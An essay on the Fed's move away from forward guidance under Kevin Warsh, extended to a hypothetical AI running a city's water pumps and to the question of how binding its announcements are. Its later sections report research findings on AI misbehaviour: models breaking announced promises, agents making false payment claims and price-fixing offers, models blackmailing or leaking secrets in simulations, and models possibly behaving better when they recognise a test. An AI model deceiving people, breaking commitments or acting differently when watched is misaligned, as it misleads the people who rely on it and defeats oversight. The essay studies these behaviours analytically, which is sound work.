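Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026, after years of arguing that it talked too much. At his first meeting as chairman, on 17 June, the Committee voted 12 to 0 to hold its rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* counted 130 words in the statement announcing the decision (Federal Reserve, 2026), compared with the usual 300 to 400. The Committee also removed language indicating that its next move was likely to be a rate cut.

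According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), the Committee had agreed that forward guidance "was not well suited to the current policy conjuncture". Some members thought it was wrong for the moment, and others thought the Fed shouldn't give it at all. Inflation had been above target for more than five years and the policy rate was far from the lower bound, so the Committee didn't need to promise to keep rates low.

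The Fed still published the dot plot, although Warsh submitted no dot. Half of the other 18 members thought the rate should be higher by the end of the year. A reporter told Warsh that markets had taken this as forward guidance, and Bloomberg's *Fed’s Warsh Signals Revamp, But Offers Little Substance on Rates* (2026) also described markets as taking the projections seriously. Warsh answered that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, with big erasers, and didn't feel bound by them even six days later. He added that each projection was only the member's single most likely scenario, which need not be more likely than not. He had to explain that the dots were Delphic because the audience had already begun to treat them as something firmer than forecasts.

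The new statement contained one unconditional promise: "The Committee will deliver price stability." This commits the Fed to a result but not to a particular interest rate. It also doesn't name a departure from the policy rule, since the Fed has always had a duty to keep prices stable. At the end of the press conference, a reporter asked Warsh which principles guided his reaction function. He warned that his answer would be "very unsatisfactory" and talked about credibility instead.

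### What Warsh expects from silence

Warsh told reporters that market prices are probably the most important source of information for central bankers. His main argument is that if investors spend their time working out how the Fed will react to news, prices only reflect what the Fed has already told them, and the Fed learns nothing from them. He wants investors to judge the data for themselves. Ehrmann and colleagues use a similar mechanism to explain why weak guidance can raise uncertainty, so the argument has some theory behind it.

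Warsh also thinks that markets fixate on the Fed's forecasts and that these forecasts constrain the Committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wants the Fed to Stop Explaining Everything*. In April he told the Senate that the Fed is human and holds on to its published forecasts for longer than it should, as ECO's *A nova Fed de Warsh* (2026) recalled. The results for New Zealand and Norway are consistent with that. *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (Hoffman, 2026) sided with him on the dot plot because the Fed's forecasting record has been poor.

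After the July meeting, Warsh claimed some early success. He noted in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that government bond yields had risen sharply in the 42 days since the June meeting, although the Fed had not changed its rate. Some of the increases were in roughly the top tenth of increases between meetings over two decades. He said that reduced guidance "may have been a factor" and that investors were learning to "play the ball, not the referee".

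Large movements in yields are weak evidence for this. The news itself may have been large, and Warsh didn't estimate how far yields would have moved on the same news if the Fed had kept its guidance. A proper test would compare how much yields respond to a surprise of a given size, say in the inflation figures, before and after June 2026. If the research on earlier guidance is right, the response should have become stronger. Even a stronger response wouldn't show whether prices reflected better information or were just more volatile. The answer matters to corporate borrowers. In *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, Daly (2026) expected them to face fresh volatility.

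### Guidance from other mouths

The Fed raised its rate by a quarter point in September, its first increase in three years, and left it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October. The September vote and the October statement revealed little about the pace of further increases. The Committee wrote that more information would help it determine the right policy, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Begleittext zum Beschluss der US-Notenbank* (2026).

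Yet the October decision surprised almost nobody. Geo News' *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook* (2026) reported that markets reacted little because top officials had already indicated they were in no rush. In *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* (2026), the economist Claudia Sahm traced one of these signals to a speech on 29 September by John Williams, president of the New York Fed. She called it "clear, accurate forward guidance" and advised readers to follow Williams and ignore the Committee's own statements and minutes.

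Sahm gives another example of what can go wrong. After the October meeting, Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, said in a radio interview that the Committee had signaled a gradual approach in September. Sahm found no such signal in the September statement, press conference or minutes. If the members shared a plan, they had not told the public about it.

The October minutes, released on 18 November, were much more informative than the statement. Cohen's *Savers and borrowers face more Fed rate hikes, minutes show* quotes them as recording that "almost all participants" thought further increases would likely be appropriate if the economy developed as they expected. This is a clear example of Delphic guidance with a condition attached, but it came three weeks after the statement. WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that investors put the chance of an increase at the 8–9 December meeting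 at nearly 95 percent.

The Fed has removed guidance from its statement, and its audience now builds a forecast from the dot plot, the minutes and the speeches of individual members. Prices can't reflect the data alone as long as those sources exist. The resulting forecast may be better or worse than a sentence agreed by the whole Committee, depending partly on how well the individual speakers represent their colleagues.

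### The case against saying less

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, accepts that markets are good at processing information. But he told American Banker that the Fed has a "huge informational advantage" about its own thinking, and that sharing that thinking with investors keeps them from "flights of fancy". Bassetto similarly concludes that announcements are useful when the central bank has private knowledge of its own intentions.

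Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, argued in November for raising the rate by half a point in December, partly because investors without guidance wouldn't know whether a quarter-point rise would lead to another in January. If investors think a quarter-point rise is the last, it adds 0.25 points to the average policy rate they expect over the next year. If they expect a second one six weeks later, it adds about 0.47 points, nearly as much as a half-point rise today. A central bank that gives no guidance may therefore have to move its rate further to have the same effect on borrowing. Warsh responds, according to WFTV, that such guidance locks the Fed into a predetermined path.

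The problem may grow as the Committee votes less often. It will still meet eight times in 2027, but one meeting will deal only with strategy, and from 2028 only six a year will include a vote on interest rates. Kelty's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* summarizes interviews that former officials gave to the New York Times. William English, a former director of the Fed's monetary affairs division, pointed out that a committee which meets very often can explain less because its next decision is never far away. Donald Kohn, who in 2003 had called the Fed's guidance a "semi-commitment", argued that clearer signals could help it avoid unusually large moves or emergency meetings.

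Sahm objects that the Fed owes the public its reasons in return for the independence Congress gave it. *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, proposes a way to meet part of this demand without forecasting interest rates. The Fed would have to publish what at least two standard policy rules prescribe and explain why it had departed from them. In July 2026 the rules in the Fed's own report prescribed a rate slightly above its target range, and the Fed gave no specific reason for staying below. Regular explanations of this kind would give people the benchmark they need to recognize an Odyssean promise if the Fed ever made one.

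The proposal is addressed to a task force on communications that Warsh announced in June. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) lists its leaders as Peter Fisher, former Brazilian central bank head Arminio Fraga and former Bank of England head Mervyn King. Warsh hoped that most of his five task forces would finish by the end of the year, and he expected changes to the projections. All five had worked out of public view until a conference on AI in mid-November, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. Kitco News' *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee* (2026) reported that press conferences are to continue at least through 2026.

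In October, ECO reports, Warsh said that he did not believe in forward guidance in the absence of a crisis. A deep slump at the lower bound, where an Odyssean promise is most useful, would probably count as a crisis. After years of silence, an announcement about future rates would certainly attract attention, but people might also take the Fed's decision to speak as a sign of how bad things were.

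## What an AI's stated intention tells its audience

People could take an AI's announcements as a sign of trouble too. A public AI is one that a public body lets carry out policy and say what it will do. Suppose such an AI runs a city's water supply and announces in February, "I will keep the reserve pumps running until June."

This AI resembles a central bank in ways that invite people to read its plans as forecasts. Its pumps affect every tap in the city, so it has far more influence over the water supply than any resident. Residents know that it uses a model of rainfall and demand, and they believe it has better information than they do about the coming spring. It can also change the outcomes it predicts. If it foresees low water pressure, it can prevent it by pumping more, just as a central bank that foresees a slump can soften it by lowering rates. So a resident who hears the announcement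 has to work out both how the pumps will affect the supply and why the AI plans to run them.

### Prediction, intention and promise

The announcement could be a prediction of the AI's own behavior. The AI may have run the pumps until June in most years with February readings like this year's, and expect to do so again. It could also express an intention, such as keeping the pressure up while workers repair a main pipe. Or the announcement could be a promise that residents can hold the AI to.

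The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction from a student who hasn't studied but an intention from one who plans to hand in a blank paper. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe separated the two by how the speaker would justify the statement. A speaker justifies a prediction with evidence, such as poor marks all year, and an intention with a reason for acting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a test. If it makes sense to ask the speaker "Why?" and expect a reason for acting, the statement expresses an intention and is not merely a prediction.

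If residents asked the AI why it intends to run the pumps, it might answer, "Because a drought is coming." That is a good reason for running them, so the announcement would pass the test for an intention and still be bad news. *Emocions, intencions i les seves expressions* explains that, on Anscombe's view, an expression of intention also describes a future event, so listeners can use it as information about what will happen. Delphic guidance likewise includes a central bank's stated intentions.

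Unlike a stated intention, a promise means the speaker owes the action to someone. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define a commitment by who owes what to whom, under what condition, by when, and what would release the debtor. An AI that has only stated an intention to keep the pumps running can stop them in a wet April without wronging anyone, but if it has promised to keep them running, it needs a release first.

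An Odyssean promise must also depart from the AI's usual rule. Suppose the AI normally stops the reserve pumps once the reservoir is 60 percent full, to save electricity. If it promises to run them until June however full the reservoir is, it will have a reason to break the promise after a wet April, just as a central bank that has promised low rates has a reason to raise them early when the economy recovers.

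### What the announcement reveals about a drought

To see how much bad news the announcement carries, suppose that one spring in five brings a drought and that the AI always foresees it. The AI would certainly announce the pumping if it foresaw a drought. Let *q* be the probability that it would make the same announcement in any other year. The probability of drought, for a resident who has heard the announcement, is then:

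$$P(\text{drought} \mid \text{announcement}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,q}$$

If *q* is 10 percent, then out of 100 years the AI makes the announcement in all 20 drought years and in 8 of the other 80, for a total of 28. A resident who hears it should put the probability of drought at 20/28, or 71 percent. The table gives results for other values of *q*.

| Chance of the announcement in a year without drought | Announcements in 100 years | Chance of drought after an announcement | Chance of drought after silence |
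|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 28 | 71 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | 60 | 33 percent | 0 |
| 100 percent | 100 | 20 percent | The AI is never silent |

The wording of the announcement and the pumping are the same in every row. What residents can infer from the announcement depends on what the AI would have said in years when it foresaw no drought, which they can't observe in the year they hear it. At 71 percent, many of them might fill their bathtubs at once and lower the pressure that the pumps are meant to protect.

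A more believable promise would not solve this. Residents can be certain that the pumps will run until June and still conclude that a drought is likely, just as some forecasters in August 2011 accepted the Fed's date and still became gloomier.

The announcement is weaker evidence of drought if the AI is a poorer forecaster. Suppose it foresees 60 percent of droughts and wrongly expects one in 10 percent of other years. It announces the pumping whenever it expects a drought, and in 10 percent of the years when it doesn't. It would then make the announcement in 64 percent of drought years and 19 percent of other years, so the announcement would raise the probability of drought to 46 percent. But residents' reactions depend on how well they think the AI forecasts. If they wrongly think it forecasts droughts perfectly, they will react as though the probability were 71 percent.

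An AI's promise conveys no bad news only if the AI would have made it regardless of its forecast. The simplest way to ensure this is to publish the rule before anyone knows the forecast. If the city announces each October that the reserve pumps will run until June, residents learn nothing about the weather from a reminder in February. The drawback is that in 80 years out of 100, the city will pay to run the pumps without a drought.

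A conditional rule would reveal less about the AI's forecast. The city could announce in October that the pumps will run until June if the reservoir is less than 60 percent full on 1 February. Residents who can check the reservoir level themselves would learn about the risk from that, and the AI's announcement would add nothing. If only the AI knows the level, its announcement does inform them. An AI that published its rule only in years when it feared a drought would reveal that fear by publishing, which is a reason to fix the publication date in advance.

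### Whether models can predict what they will do

An AI's announcement is of little use if the AI then does something else. Researchers have tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, do what they say they will. Such models could well write a public AI's announcements.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests with the models' predictions of their own behavior. In one set, a questioner objected after a model answered an exam question correctly, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in. The rate varied by subject, so a model with accurate self-knowledge should have predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A value of 1 would mean that predictions rose and fell exactly with behavior, and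 0 that the two were unrelated.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | +0.35 |
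| Measured behavior of other models | +0.53 |

The models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI in general. Each model's predictions also correlated almost as strongly with what other models did (0.25) as with what it did itself (0.27). The models seem able to predict roughly how AI systems behave, but little about how they differ from one another.

Models gave more flattering answers when the question named them as the subject. When a high rate of a behavior was harmful, they estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer. Larger models did not describe themselves more accurately, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

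Training can make models slightly better at predicting their own behavior. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses and took the models' success as a sign that they had privileged access to themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior, predictions improved for the kind of behavior in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their new predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

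These results concern predictions more than intentions. An AI can be bad at guessing how often it gives in to objections and still carry out a plan, especially if the plan is written into the instructions it reads every day. Other tests come closer to a single decision. In one from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a model predicts what it will conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step, but this is still a forecast and not a commitment to reach that conclusion.

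### Stated choices and actual choices

Economists distinguish between what people say they prefer (stated preferences) and what they choose (revealed preferences). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing a model's stated principles with its decisions in detailed scenarios.

A model's stated choices can be very consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and built a ranking for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices not used to build them. But as the title indicates, such preferences do not reliably motivate what a model does. A public AI might consistently say which districts should get water first and still divide the water differently.

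A better method is to make models perform the tasks they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this with 20 models, which picked the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews psychological studies in which people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas also failed to predict what they did in real ones. This gap is a reason to look at what a central banker or an AI has done, not to trust the banker's hypothetical answers more than the AI's.

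### Whether models keep promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used six games to test whether nine models keep their word. Each model read the rules, the move it had supposedly announced in public, and the other players' announced moves, then chose its real move in private. In one game, a player who volunteers gets nothing, a player who leaves it to others gets one dollar, and everyone loses five dollars if nobody volunteers. If a model and another player had both announced that they would volunteer, the model could gain a dollar by backing out, at no cost to the others.

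On average, models departed from the announced move in 56.6 percent of scenarios, and the rate ranged from 29.4 percent for a small Qwen model to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models departed 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when their gain would harm it. In most cases, the model's written reasoning showed little sign that it was breaking its word.

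These results are weak evidence about real promises. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never chose to make them. They also instructed each model to maximize its payoff, and the game ended after one round, so breaking a promise had no later consequences. A central bank in that position would have no reason to keep its word either. The results do show that a sentence recording a past announcement has little influence on most of these models when they are instructed to maximize something else.

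*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines promises that models made on their own initiative. In 20 simulations, each meant to last a year, 13 models ran competing vending-machine businesses and emailed one another. When they promised in an ordinary email to transfer money or goods, they kept the promise 31.5 percent of the time. When the email also contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices, they kept it 56.9 percent of the time. Some of the unkept promises may have been offers that the other business never took up. Still, the result suggests that the honesty of the rest of a message is a poor guide to whether the sender will keep its promise.

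The vending-machine models also made 137 false claims about payments, although they could have checked each one against their bank records. If a public AI reported that it had kept its pumps running, residents would be wise to check the report against the meter.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples of models keeping and breaking their word in a game where two models repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In one trial, Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and it did. In another, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Claude also once described a plan as cooperation when the plan was for both sides to defect, so an observer may have to check what an AI means by a word before judging whether it has kept a promise. These selected examples don't show how common each outcome is.

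An AI may also promise something it can't do. A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user writes. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests of this kind. When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 45.9 percent of the replies from four small models contained an impossible promise or a false claim to have done something. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 percent, though it also judged the replies. Telling the small models that they could act only when a user wrote to them lowered their failure rate to 25 percent.

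Whether the AI can keep such a promise depends on what the operator has set up. The water AI can't promise to run pumps until June if its access to the controls ends in April, even if it seems sincere and has a good record. It also can't promise on behalf of the engineers who repair the pumps. Tang and colleagues treat promises about what a third party will do as empty unless the AI can delegate the task.

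### How people take a machine's promise

*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) compared promises from a humanoid robot, a human actress and a computer in a box. Each of 162 students could take 5 euros or trust the partner. A trusted partner could keep 14 euros and leave the student with nothing, or take 10 euros and roll a die, which gave the student a five in six chance of 12 euros. Before the student decided, the partner either made a promise, such as "I will roll the dice", or said something that promised nothing, such as "Good luck!" All three partners used the same sentences. The table shows how many students trusted the partner.

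| Partner | After a message without a promise | After a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 76 percent | 84 percent |
| Human | 54 percent | 68 percent |
| Computer box | 74 percent | 79 percent |

Promises raised trust slightly for all three partners, but none of the increases was statistically significant. Among students who found the human partner very human-like, a promise raised trust from 53 to 86 percent. For the robot, the rise from 85 to 100 percent was only suggestive. These groups had 10 to 15 people each. The students also rated human-likeness after playing, so trusting the robot may have made it seem more human, instead of the other way round.

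Newer systems can converse freely, which may matter more than looking human. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated game of cooperation against GPT-5.2. When the players could chat with the AI before each game, their cooperation rose from 49 to 84 percent, no lower than with a human partner. But they tended to match a human partner's behavior, whereas they cooperated with the AI whatever it did. The AI rarely broke off cooperation first, so this trust did them little harm. It might have been more harmful against the models in the vending-machine simulations.

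People may also judge betrayal by a language model more as they would judge betrayal by a person. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 83.3 percent of participants said they condemned betrayal by a language model more strongly than by a fixed-rule program. A public AI that breaks a promise in fluent language might therefore lose more goodwill than an automatic valve that shuts off early.

None of these experiments involved an AI with public powers, and apparently no experiment has yet. The water announcement is hard to interpret because it may reflect private knowledge of a coming drought. The robot that promises to roll the die has no such knowledge, so the student only has to decide whether to believe it. The experiments therefore show that people sometimes trust a machine's promise, but they can't show whether people would take it as a forecast of trouble.

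A suitable experiment would give the AI a private weather forecast and let it announce its pumping plans to residents, who must decide how much water to store. The researchers would vary whether the announcement was ambiguous or a plain promise, and whether the AI had published its pumping rule before seeing the forecast. They would ask residents for two separate estimates, how likely the pumps were to run and how likely a drought was. A plain promise might raise only the estimate for the pumps, or it might raise both.

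### Where the comparison with a central bank breaks down

In some ways a public AI should be easier to interpret. A reporter who asked Warsh about his reaction function learned little, but an AI can answer thousands of questions about what it would do in other cases. The most useful question, which concerns *q*, is whether it would have made the same announcement if it had foreseen a wet spring. Its answer would be weak evidence, given how poorly models describe themselves, but engineers could also give a copy of the AI the records of a wet year and see what it announces.

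Suppose they ran the copy 100 times on records from years without drought, and it announced the pumping in 50 of those runs. *q* would then be about 50 percent, and a resident who heard the real announcement could put the probability of drought at about 33 percent. With a margin of error of 10 points in *q*, that probability would be between 29 and 38 percent. Nobody can rerun the Fed's Committee with different data, so economists have to estimate its rule from decades of decisions.

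But a copy can mislead if the test differs from the real job. When Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict models' behavior by observing them in newly invented scenarios, the average correlation was only 0.14. They also couldn't rule out that models recognized some tests and behaved better in them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in a simulated company. Models that had done well on ordinary safety tests sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when they had freedom to act and conflicting goals. Engineers should therefore test the water AI on real past records, with its actual tools and instructions. Even then, the worst droughts matter most, and engineers will have few records of them.

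A new AI also lacks a long record. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that, in the theory of cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody can be meaningless, but can inform people if the speaker and audience want similar things. A history of reliable behavior can also make them credible. The Riksbank's audience has seen its forecasts change many times and knows how the bank handles them. The water AI's audience would start with no such record, and would have to start again whenever the city replaced the AI with a new version. Other models' behavior was the best predictor that Blandfort and Pawar tested, so the records of other AI systems could partly fill the gap, though they would help less where models differ more.

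The biggest difference from a central bank is that an operator can alter an AI. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) attributes whether models act on their own moral judgment to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behavior. If that is right, retraining could change whether the water AI acts on its stated intentions without changing how its announcements sound. When a central bank gains members who disagree with the old ones, the public knows who they are and how they vote, but a city could change its AI's instructions overnight without telling anyone.

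It is also unclear who could release the AI from its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in simulated workplace chats with several people. The larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even someone they owed nothing. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. If the water AI behaved like the larger models, an official who wanted to save electricity in April could end the pumping with one message. Residents would therefore need to know that the city had also bound itself, for example with a lock on the pump controls or a proof of how the program must behave.

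## Binding an AI to an announced action

The Fed has only its reputation to hold it to a promise. A city that lets an AI run its reserve pumps can also prove how the program behaves, publish the code, lock the pump controls or sign a contract. Any of these could provide the binding commitment that a central bank lacks, but some would constrain the program, and others the pumps or the city itself.

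### Proving what a program will do

A formal proof shows that a program behaves in a stated way for every input that meets certain conditions, whereas a test can only try some of those inputs. Engineers might prove that if the reservoir is less than 60 percent full on 1 February, the program will send the pumps an "on" signal every hour until 1 June. A wet April would not change that, and neither would an official's request to save electricity, as long as the proof covers every message the program can receive.

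Engineers have proved such things about real software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research program she directs, Nora Ammann describes an American military project whose verified components withstood sustained trial attacks, even aboard a manned helicopter. She adds that the work of proof has grown quickly with system size. A language model is harder still to verify because it consists of billions of learned numbers instead of written instructions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one way around this, using ordinary, verifiable software for the key parts of a system. In the water supply, a small conventional program could stand between the language model and the pumps, and only that program would need a proof.

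### What the proof does not cover

The proof concerns signals, but residents care about water. To get from one to the other, engineers must assume that the pumps work, the power stays on and the pipes hold. Dalrymple and colleagues call the mathematical description of such assumptions a world model, and a proof about outcomes holds only relative to it. They give a simple formula for the damage that errors in the model can do. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, then behavior that engineers have proved within the model will occur in reality with a probability of at least:

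$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the water model has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong on any one day, the probability that the guarantee holds for all 120 days from 1 February to 1 June is 0.999 to the power of 120, or about 89 percent.

The city may also replace the program, and a proof about one version does not apply to the next. Even if the city keeps the program, residents need evidence that the pumps are running the version the engineers analyzed. Ammann treats this as an open problem and writes that an outsider needs good reason to trust that a proof concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

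A proof also has no effect on people who don't believe it. Ammann writes that it is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Few residents could follow a proof about pump software. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a simple program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so people need to understand only that program. That would help an engineer at the water regulator, but most residents would still have to trust the regulator.

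Residents who accept the proof can still take the announcement as a sign of drought, because the proof doesn't show why the city wants the pumps on.

### Code that others can read

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player hands over a program that reads the other players' programs before it acts. Suppose two cities share an underground water source. Each gains 3 if both pump sparingly and 1 if both pump heavily. If only one pumps heavily, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each city does better by pumping heavily whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

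Now each city submits a program with the instruction "pump sparingly if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise pump heavily". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls such a program a CliqueBot. If both cities submit it, each gains 3. A city that substitutes a greedier program gains only 1, because the other city's program then pumps heavily too. Neither city can do better by changing only its own program, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. He proved that such equilibria can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets more than the others could limit it to.

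The test for identical code fails if one city writes its program in C++ and the other in Python. Both will then pump heavily, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) cites earlier researchers who found the test too fragile for practical use and proposed programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

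Another design cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 5 percent, two such programs run a chain of about 20 simulations on average before one cooperates outright and ends it. With three players, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the chain may never end. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a more practical method, in which language models read the other side's code and estimate what it will do. It lacks the certainty of a proof, since a language model can misread code.

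Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Both cities could submit programs that always pump heavily, and neither would gain by changing its own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows more generally that any stable set of fixed choices in the original game remains stable when players submit programs.

If the published code were readable and included the rule for making announcements, experts could also calculate how often the AI would announce the pumping in years without a drought, instead of estimating this from repeated runs. The calculation would apply only if the city ran the code it had published.

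### Locks outside the program

A lock on the pump controls works no matter which program the city installs. The city could put the pumps on a timer that keeps the power on until 1 June, and give one key to the water department and another to the regulator. Residents would also find a lock easier to understand than a proof.

A lock that keeps an AI to its announced action through a wet April also keeps it to that action when a main bursts in March and the pumps ought to stop. Somebody must therefore be able to open the lock, and that person can also end the promise. The Bank of England had a similar problem with the exit conditions in its 2013 guidance.

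Dalrymple and colleagues describe a design for self-driving cars that could help limit when the lock opens. Monitors check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. In the water supply, the lock could open automatically when sensors detect a sudden loss of pressure. An official who only wanted to save electricity could not trigger it. The city could still break its promise by sending a crew to remove the whole device, but that would be slower and more visible.

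### Contracts and laws

A contract binds the city, so it still holds if someone changes the program or removes a lock. Suppose the city agrees to pay a hospital $100,000 if it stops the pumps before 1 June. Stopping them in mid-April, six weeks early, would save $20,000 a week in electricity, or $120,000 in total, so the city would be $20,000 ahead after paying the penalty. The penalty has to exceed the most the city might save by stopping early. Even then, the hospital could accept a payment to release the city from the contract without asking the residents.

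A law can protect everyone, but the legislature that passed it can amend it. So far, laws about AI have often dealt with publishing plans. In a post about its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced AI to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A duty to publish makes it easier to notice when a developer changes its plan, but doesn't prevent the change unless the law also fixes what the plan must contain.

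### How a developer revised its promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The pledge resembled an Odyssean promise because the company would be most tempted to continue when rivals were advancing and its safeguards weren't ready.

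Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still commits to delaying highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can also pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

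Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said the capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

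The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

A promise that the speaker may withdraw as soon as it looks burdensome is close to a statement of intention. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document, and that it changed the pledge openly before the situation it feared had arisen. But people outside the company who relied on the pledge have no vote on changes. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose them, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The changelog in the July edition of the policy (2026) lists four more revisions since February. The new commitment is also harder to check than a central bank's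 unemployment threshold, because it lapses when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's explanation also included a forecast that a race in which others carried on without strong safeguards was "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". This could leave a reader more worried about the whole industry and less sure of what Anthropic would do.

A city could avoid part of this problem by deciding in October that no change to its pumping rule will take effect before 1 June. It could still revise the rule for later years, but not for the spring when residents are relying on it.

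### Guarantees that depend on people

Dalrymple and colleagues want to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. They combine a world model with a specification of which effects are acceptable and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. This is easiest when the world model describes only machines, but it will often have to describe people too. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing possible behaviors for each person and proving that the system is safe under all of them.

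People may also change their behavior in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. Its record may stop being a good guide to its future safety if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

In the water supply, the announcement alone can change behavior. Suppose the reserves suffice if demand rises by less than 10 percent, and that demand rises by 0.3 percent for each point by which the believed chance of drought exceeds 20 percent. If *b* is that believed chance, the rise in demand, in percent, is:

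$$d = 0.3\,(b - 20)$$

After the announcement, residents put the chance at 71 percent if they thought the AI rarely made the same announcement in other years, and at 33 percent if they thought it did so in half of them.

| Believed chance of drought | Rise in demand | Do the reserves suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0 | Yes |
| 33 percent | 4 percent | Yes |
| 71 percent | 15 percent | No |
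| 100 percent | 24 percent | No |

The AI runs the pumps for the same hours in every row, so whether this is safe depends on how residents read the announcement. A proof that treated demand as fixed would miss this dependence. The guarantee also requires *b* to stay below about 53 percent, the point at which demand has risen by 10 percent. If residents who read the announcement as a promise still put the chance of drought at 20 percent, and those who read it as a forecast put it at 71 percent, the reserves suffice as long as fewer than about 65 percent of residents read it as a forecast.

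The engineers could instead follow the advice to cover every possible behavior. They would then need reserves for a 24 percent rise in demand, in case everyone became certain of a drought. This is safer but could be expensive, and it still relies on the 0.3 figure being right.

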